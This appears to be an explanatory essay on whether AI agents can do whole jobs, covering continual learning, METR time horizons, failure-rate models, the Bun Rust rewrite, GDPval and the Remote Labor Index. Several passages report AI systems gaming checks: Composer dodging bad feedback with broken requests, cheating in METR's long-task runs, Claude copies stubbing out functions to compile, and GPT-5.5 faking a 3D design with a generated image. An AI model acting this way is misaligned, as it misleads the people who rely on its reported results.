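In many offices, the cost of retraining may determine whether an AI that can't learn on the job is practical. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned that she had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that training a model for that would be easy. Patel argues that building a training process for each such task isn't worth the money, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently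 and has many small tasks like this one.

Suppose a task takes 20 hours a year at $50 an hour, and a trained model could do all of it for almost nothing. If the training costs $5,000, it takes five years to pay for itself. If an AI agent could set up the same training for $200, the training would pay for itself in less than three months. Much of the disagreement between Patel and Greenblatt is about how soon AI agents will be able to do this.

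Developers can also train common skills into a model once, for everybody. Patel accepts that this makes sense for tools such as web browsers and terminals (windows for typing commands to a computer), but he doubts that it can cover the parts of a job that are specific to one company and change from day to day.

Machines that retain what they learn could go well beyond people by pooling their experience. If 1,000 copies of a model each worked 40 hours a week and combined what they learned, the model would gain nearly 22 years of one person's working experience every week. Much of that experience would be repetitive, and the copies would have to combine it without overwriting older knowledge. But human employees can't pool experience this way, because they can pass on what they know only by talking, writing and demonstrating. Patel expects that a model able to learn on the job could soon become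 superintelligent in effect, even without better algorithms, because it would be learning every job at once.

Greenblatt adds that this might go slowly if learning efficiently from each example takes a lot of computing. He estimates that a brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. A method that learned as well as a person with as little computing would therefore produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once.

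The forecasts differ by several years. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, replied that he gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because automated research would speed up the discovery of methods. In December Patel expected an early form of continual learning within a year and human-level learning five to ten years after that. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

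### Systems that learn from use

At least one company now continually retrains its model on what customers do with it. Cursor, which makes programming software, releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, a course website, reports that Cursor announced this in March 2026 and that the company turns customers' reactions to the current version into reward signals, which it uses to train an improved version.

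The gains so far are small. According to a daily.dev summary of the company's own measurements, customers kept Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waited 10.3% less for a response. The model also found ways to avoid bad marks without doing better work. It produced broken tool requests and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. This is the weakness Greenblatt described, since a system that learns from feedback can learn to please whatever produces it.

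Composer's learning from use lasts, but it is not the kind Patel wants from an employee. The company trains one model on billions of tokens from all its customers, so a preference that only one customer has will hardly affect it. Social media feeds have also adapted to their users for years, though they learn only what to show next. Transformer reported in January 2026 that the weights of the leading general models no longer change after deployment, so a user who praises or corrects an answer has no immediate effect on them.

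Some experimental designs change their weights while they run. Google's Titans adds a small memory module to a frozen model and updates it whenever the input is surprising. In Nested Learning, another Google design, some layers change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve what the model has already learned. Google built a model called HOPE on this principle, and it outperformed standard language models on several benchmarks and forgot less.

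But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters (weights), compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less", and HOPE's lead author doubted that his method would be enough. The results on forgetting are encouraging, but the tests didn't measure whether HOPE could pick up a new skill in a real setting, so they provide very little evidence about whether it could learn a job.

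Developers also have reasons to keep the weights fixed. A model that learned directly from its users could pick up racist language from a few of them, and well-meaning users could gradually damage what it learned in training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that has kept changing since it was tested. A bank might prefer an assistant that forgets everything overnight to one it has to retest every week.

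### A chain of forgetful experts

Without lasting memory, an AI would do a long job like a relay of experts, each of whom is new to the work, reads the notes, makes some progress and leaves notes for the next. The research organisation Ought set up a similar experiment with people, called relay programming, in which programmers took short turns on a problem and passed it on to somebody new.

Suppose programmers take ten-minute turns on a problem, and each needs three minutes to read the previous programmer's notes and two to write new ones. Only half of each turn goes into the problem, so 30 hours of work would take 60 hours and 360 turns. If the notes grew until they took eight minutes to read, no time would be left for the problem. A language model has much less trouble with handovers because it reads quickly and its turns can be long. It also hands over to a copy with the same skills,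 while a programmer may hand over to someone less skilled.

Lost information is more serious for a model. Suppose its context window fills up once in each of the analyst's 30 hours of work, so there are 29 handovers. If each new summary replaces the old one and has a 98% chance of keeping any given detail, that detail has about a 56% chance of surviving to the end. A file that every copy can add to, but none can rewrite, prevents this loss. But the file eventually becomes too long to read in full, and the copies have to search it.

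Whether a relay can replace one expert therefore depends on the job. A relay should work well when the job splits into parts with results that someone can write down and check, such as a table of late deliveries or a function that passes its tests. That covers a large part of programming and much of the supplier report. A relay works less well when the result depends on understanding that builds slowly, as in a long negotiation or a novel. Ngo expected that people could almost always split long projects into smaller tasks, but someone has to understand the whole project well enough to split it.

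Companies already depend on handovers to some extent, because employees leave. When an analyst who writes quarterly reports changes jobs, her successor gets her files and perhaps a week of conversations with her, and the next few reports may be worse. A machine without lasting memory is in the successor's position every quarter, except that it can read all her files in an afternoon and can't phone her to ask what she meant.

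## Endurance, as working without rest and as staying on course

An AI system can start its next session as soon as the last one ends. If it worked all 168 hours of the week, it would work 4.2 times as many hours as an employee who works 40. Over a year, it would work nearly 4.8 times as many hours as an employee who works 230 eight-hour days.

People can't close much of this gap by working longer. In 2014 the economist John Pencavel studied output records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week, and more slowly after that. Workers who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. The threshold for office work may be different, but a person who tried to match a machine's 168 hours would get much less than 4.2 times as much done as in a 40-hour week.

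In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom writes that brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. This is true of the chips, but the software running on them can still get worse during a long run, for example by forgetting earlier findings. Vinge expected even a very fast mind to "burn out".

The factor of 4.2 also matters less when a firm can divide the work, by hiring four people or running three shifts, than when one worker has to see a job through. If the analyst starts her 30 hours of active work on the supplier report at nine on Monday and works eight hours a day, she finishes at three on Thursday afternoon. A machine working at her pace without a break finishes at three on Tuesday afternoon. Waiting for colleagues, who don't work at night, would delay both.

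An agent that works without rest is unsupervised for 128 of the week's 168 hours if its supervisor works a 40-hour week. If it misunderstands its task at five on Friday afternoon, it can spend 64 hours on the wrong thing before anyone comes in at nine on Monday. The value of the extra hours therefore depends on how long the agent can stay on course.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure of staying on course is METR's 50% time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length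 of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts (two hours for attempts of one hour and four hours). Where METR has no reliable human times, it estimates the length.

METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If $t$ is the length of a task and $T$ is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

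$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^b}$$

where $b$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent can also run for days on a job made of short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

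The human times come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than an employee who knows the project. A newcomer might need 50 hours for the supplier report that takes the analyst 30, so METR would count it as a 50-hour task.

### The latest values

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026.

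| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 |

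METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Success or failure on one or two of those tasks can change the estimate a lot. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon could be as short as one working day or longer than a working week.

Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

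The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. METR ignores failed human attempts when it computes a task's length, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, about 129 days in METR's current fit, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate, although the analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

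On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

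Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, argues that even programming benchmarks overstate what agents do in practice. It cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

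### A constant rate of failure

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use for most jobs, so an employer would want to know its horizon at 80% or 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human minutes. Its chance of finishing then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

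$$p(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

A task would have a constant failure rate if it consisted of many steps and one failed step ruined the whole. Twenty steps that are each 95% reliable, for example, all succeed only 36% of the time. Doubling the length of such a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains how a system can do a day's work and still be unable to do two days' work by repeating the process.

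For $p = 0.8$, the 80% horizon is $0.32\,T$. The 99% horizon is about $T/70$, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

On METR's original set of tasks, the prediction became less accurate as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's results as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 at 80%, compared with a predicted 44. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, which implies 93 minutes at 80%, but METR estimated 27.

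Part of the gap for Opus 4.5 was probably noise. METR (2026) reported that expanding its set of tasks in January 2026 raised the model's 50% horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. After a further correction in March, Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 95 minutes, which is within the confidence interval of 21 to 105 minutes.

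METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so a model's results on long tasks affect both. If a model solves a few very long tasks but fails some short ones, the curve becomes flatter, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones. On METR's formula, the 80% horizon is $T \times 4^{-1/b}$, where $T$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ is the steepness of the curve. The first version of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.86. The original figures for Opus 4.5 imply a flatter curve, with a $b$ of 0.58.

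A single smooth curve may not suit these tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model's success rate is close to 80% throughout the 2-to-30-minute range, small changes in its results could move its 80% horizon to anywhere in that range. This may have affected the 27-minute estimate for Opus 4.5, which is just inside it.

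### Failure rates that fall during a task

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another analyst had refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is Ord's original model. A $k$ below 1 means that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Every AI model had a $k$ below 1. Most were near 0.6, and this changed little as models improved. Better models made fewer errors at every stage, but their failure rates fell over the course of a task in much the same pattern as those of weaker models.

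With $k = 0.6$, the 80% horizon is $0.15\,T$. The table compares both versions of Ord's model with the values METR read off its own curve.

| Model | Constant rate, 80% horizon in minutes | Falling rate, $k = 0.6$ | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 | 44 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 114 | 54 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 232 | 109 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 124 | 58 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 52 | 54 |
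| Claude Mythos Preview | 336 | 158 | 186 |

The constant rate overestimates the number for all six models. The falling rate comes closer for each, though only barely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison isn't an independent test, because the value of $k$ came from earlier METR data and the six models did many of the same tasks.

For people, $k$ was about 0.37, so their failure rate falls faster than the models' does. Suppose a person and an AI model have the same 50% horizon and attempt a task ten times as long. The person would succeed about 20% of the time and the model 6%. At a constant failure rate, the chance of success would be 0.1%. On very short tasks, the person would be less reliable than the model.

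People may do better on long tasks because they notice and fix their earlier mistakes. Ord saw signs of this in 2025. The people in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. He wrote that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but his formula gives 0.4%, so the contrast is greater than he thought.

But he also offered a less interesting explanation. METR's human results combine people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant failure rate, the weaker ones would drop out early, and the group's rate would appear to fall. Mixing easy and hard tasks can have the same effect on an AI model's results, so the falling rate doesn't prove that agents recover from errors.

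Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a $k$ closer to that of humans, because that would explain its long 50% horizon and short 80% horizon. Its $k$ was ordinary, which puzzled him. He also warns that the falling-rate model fits no better than METR's curve, although its 99% horizon is one twentieth as long. So nobody can say with much confidence how long a task today's agents can do with 99% reliability.

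### Trying the report again

Suppose a machine has a 16-hour horizon for work like the supplier report, and count the report as a 30-hour task. At a constant failure rate, its chance of success is

$$2^{-30/16} \approx 0.27$$

On average it would need about 3.7 attempts ($1/0.27$). With a falling rate and $k = 0.6$, the chance is 36% and the average is 2.7 attempts, so the choice of model matters less here than for very reliable work. A machine 60 times as fast as the analyst would take half an hour per attempt, so 3.7 attempts would take under two hours. At the constant rate, it would need ten attempts, or five hours, to have a 95% chance of at least one good report.

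Repeated attempts require somebody to recognise the failures, since a firm that used the first report without checking it would get a bad one 73% of the time. Paying people to check can also cost more than the machine's attempts.

Checking earlier reduces the waste. If the analyst divides the job into six parts of five hours each, the machine has an 80% chance of completing each part, given the constant failure rate. Because it repeats only the parts it fails, the whole report takes about 37 hours' worth of work on average, compared with 110 if the machine has to start again after each failure. But the analyst has to check six intermediate results instead of one finished report, and some errors, such as relying on an outdated contract, may not show until the end.

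Retrying also doesn't help with a report that the machine always gets wrong, and METR's data suggest that such tasks are common. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the example with a 27% success rate, suppose that the machine always succeeds on 15% of the reports, succeeds half the time on 24%, and always fails on 61%. The average is still 27%, but the machine would complete only 39% of the reports even with unlimited retries. After five failures on a report, a firm should probably give it to a person.

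### Running a business for months

Running a business is ongoing work in which early mistakes affect what comes later. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to test models on this kind of work. A model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and track deliveries. Each decision is easy, so the test mostly measures whether the model can keep making sensible ones.

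In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the test. But in its worst run the model sold nothing and ended with less than it started with. All the models had runs that went off course, for example because they treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and they rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

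Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a revised version of the test, which covers a simulated year, with about $8,000. The revised test is different enough that this result is not directly comparable with the $2,200. A profit in a simulation is also weak evidence of what would happen with real customers and suppliers.

### Eleven days on Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a long job that copies of Claude completed with a usable result. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language. They finished in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which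 owns Bun, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, so both the estimate and the choice of example may favour the company.

The copies needed no rest and worked at all hours. On one night they recorded 306 sets of changes between two and three in the morning. If all 64 had run for the full 11 days, they would have worked almost 17,000 hours, compared with about 5,500 for three engineers in a year, so they did not necessarily need fewer hours than people. Their work was also interrupted several times when the computer ran out of disk space and crashed.

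Three years of an engineer's work is far beyond any horizon METR has measured. At a constant failure rate, a system with a 16-hour horizon would have practically no chance of finishing it as one task. But the job divided well, because the old program had 1,448 files, and 5,500 hours spread evenly over them is less than four hours each. The same system would complete a four-hour task about 84% of the time, and other copies could look for the failures.

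Sumner did much of the work of dividing up the project. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies. He had copies work out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, and he read through the results himself. He tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

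He then spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. About two minutes into the full translation, the copies began interfering with one another's files, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile (turn into a program a computer can run), some replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Copies had also started writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Without his corrections, the copies might have spent many nights working on a program full of empty functions.

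Bun's existing tests mattered at least as much. They contain more than a million checks and are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the copies wrote the new code in about two days, but none of it compiled at that point. Most of the remaining time went into finding and fixing errors. Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors, each of which gave the copies a specific problem to solve. When the full tests first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six types of computer, after checking that the copies had not skipped any.

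The tests still missed some bugs. Sumner's team found and fixed 19 that the translation had introduced, many of them in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

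## How well AI does whole jobs

Most professional work has no automatic tests like Bun's, so a client or manager has to decide whether to accept a report or design. Two benchmarks from 2025 use human judges to make this decision. GPT-5 scored 39% against human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of office tasks, but only 1.7% on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Each includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product an expert delivered. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. The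 experts estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled human and AI deliverables. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the expert's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. With that many ties, the model and the experts would each have scored 57% if their work were equally good, so the graders clearly preferred the model's work overall.

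The grading is noisy, since two human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. It was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate the cases where GPT-5 had lost to a human, and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ones, about 3% of the total, covered failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of the comparisons, roughly 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use and about 2% were catastrophic. A firm might accept the 18% if errors were easy to spot, but in medicine or law the harm from even the 2% could outweigh all the savings.

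### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. They bought work samples from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements, games and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200.

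An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, the evaluators allow the agent similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
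| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Manus, the best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects graded by then.) Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so 15.8% is probably out of date.

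Many of the early failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data visualisation.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when they reject nearly every deliverable. Mazeika and colleagues also reviewed every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, and regraded 50 random projects without finding any that had been wrongly rejected. They expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

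### Why the scores differ so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their work | Mostly completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings |
| Information provided | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| Questions to the client | None | None |
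| Do judges know which work is the AI's? | Not officially | Yes |

Length doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on the freelance projects, even though these take four times as long as GDPval's tasks. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and got steadily worse on longer ones. Within the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project took people. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled professional but still too hard for the agents, while some art and programming projects that would take a person hours take the agents minutes. METR's time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder, therefore fits these projects poorly.

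The type of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks require text or an ordinary office file, which models handle well. An agent that designs a ring has to produce a correct 3D model and realistic images of it, then look at both and notice what is wrong. GPT-5.5 once avoided this kind of work by using an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

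The choice of projects also lowered the scores on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing projects because AI could already do many of them. The automation rate therefore underestimates how much of all freelance work AI could do, although the index also leaves out work that may be harder for AI, such as tutoring.

Poor equipment explains some of the early results. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. In the July 2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better equipment, and nobody has published an estimate of how much each contributed.

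The instructions can't explain much of the gap, because both benchmarks provide all the necessary information. But such complete instructions probably make both scores higher than they would be in an office. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find a number in the files, and GPT-5 did worse. In one of the five programming tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent at low reasoning effort succeeded 47% of the time with the original problem report, and more than 99% of the time across ten more structured versions. Higher effort also raised the success rate to 99% with the original report, so more reasoning can sometimes make up for vague instructions.

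Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take experts about two hours each. Its folders contain duplicates, half-finished work and files from unrelated projects. The best model in February 2026 scored only 30%, although these tasks are much shorter than GDPval's. Clutter may not be the only reason for the low score, because the test's makers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

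A person could ask what a vague request means. The first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index were told not to ask questions, and GDPval gives agents no way to ask, so these benchmarks can't show whether an agent would know when to ask. If half of a firm's requests could mean two things and an agent guesses right half the time, it will misread a quarter of all requests. Taking a minute to ask would prevent nearly all of these mistakes.

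### Research without a known answer

The freelancers and experts had completed the work in both benchmarks, so a good answer to every task already existed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors graded the agents' responses.

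The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got a similar result on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly if its approach differs from theirs. Still, the result fits METR's experience with test designs, where models also did the technical work much better than the part that needed judgement.

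An AI agent's success can depend on human help. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or an hour spent rescuing a failed experiment, so the figure doesn't measure how much labour the agents saved. But because some successes depend on help, a success rate can overstate the share of work an agent can do alone. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks and needed help with half of those successes, they would complete only 30% unaided.

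### What a finished task costs

Whether AI is human-level at human cost depends on the price of a finished task, which includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking. Suppose that a firm lets a model try a task, has an expert check the result, and has the expert do the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The average cost is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the cost of running the model, $R$ the cost of the check, $w$ the chance that the result is good enough, and $H$ the cost of having the expert do the task. The attempt saves money only if $wH$ is greater than $M + R$.

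Patwardhan and colleagues applied this formula to time and money on GDPval. An expert needs 404 minutes to do the average task and 109 minutes to check a model's version. GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes. Trying GPT-5 first therefore saves time only if its win rate exceeds 28%.

| Model | Win rate | Speed gain without checking | With one checked attempt | With repeated checked attempts |
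|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o, the fastest model in the table, would waste the expert's time, while GPT-5, the slowest, would save her the most time. Counting repeated attempts shrinks GPT-5's apparent 474-fold cost saving to 1.63-fold, or about $220 per task instead of $361. Even a model that always succeeded would be only 3.6 times as fast as the expert if she spent 109 minutes checking each result.

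These estimates could be wrong in either direction. An expert who used a model every day would probably check its work faster than a grader seeing a task for the first time, and the calculation leaves out the time managers often spend checking human work. But it also leaves out the damage from a disastrous mistake, and the last column is too optimistic if the model always fails at some tasks, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

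On the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or about $7 per project attempted. Running an agent cost an average of $2.34 per project, leaving less than $5 to pay someone to check the result. If Fable 5's successes were worth the average project price, each attempt would save about $100 in freelance fees ($632.60 × 0.158). Its budget was up to $150 per project, so attempts that used the whole budget would have lost money on average.

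Firms can't yet avoid the cost of human checking by having another model check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human ratings of older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a firm could use it to help choose a model, but not to decide whether to send a drawing to a client.

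### Why cheaper tokens may not make tasks cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular task.

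Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. A firm that always buys the best model may therefore pay more per task every year, though it also gets better work, while a firm that keeps using last year's model for last year's tasks will pay much less.

Token use also affects the price of a task. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a leaderboard for long professional tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the 122 tasks with 21.5 million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% with 5.1 million. If output tokens were the only cost, Opus 5.5's price per token would have to be about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's for the two to cost the same per passed task.

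Customers also pay for the text an agent reads. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, stored text that the agent reread made up about 90% of the tokens at low effort, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens but more than half of the bill. A customer can't predict the cost of a job from one advertised price without knowing the mix of tokens.

Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that develops software for building websites, made a more direct comparison by testing models on 21 programming tasks, with three runs each. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 cost $75 in total ($1.29 per successful run) and Opus 5 cost $120 ($2.07 per successful run). Anthropic's Fable models usually cost more per token than its Opus models.

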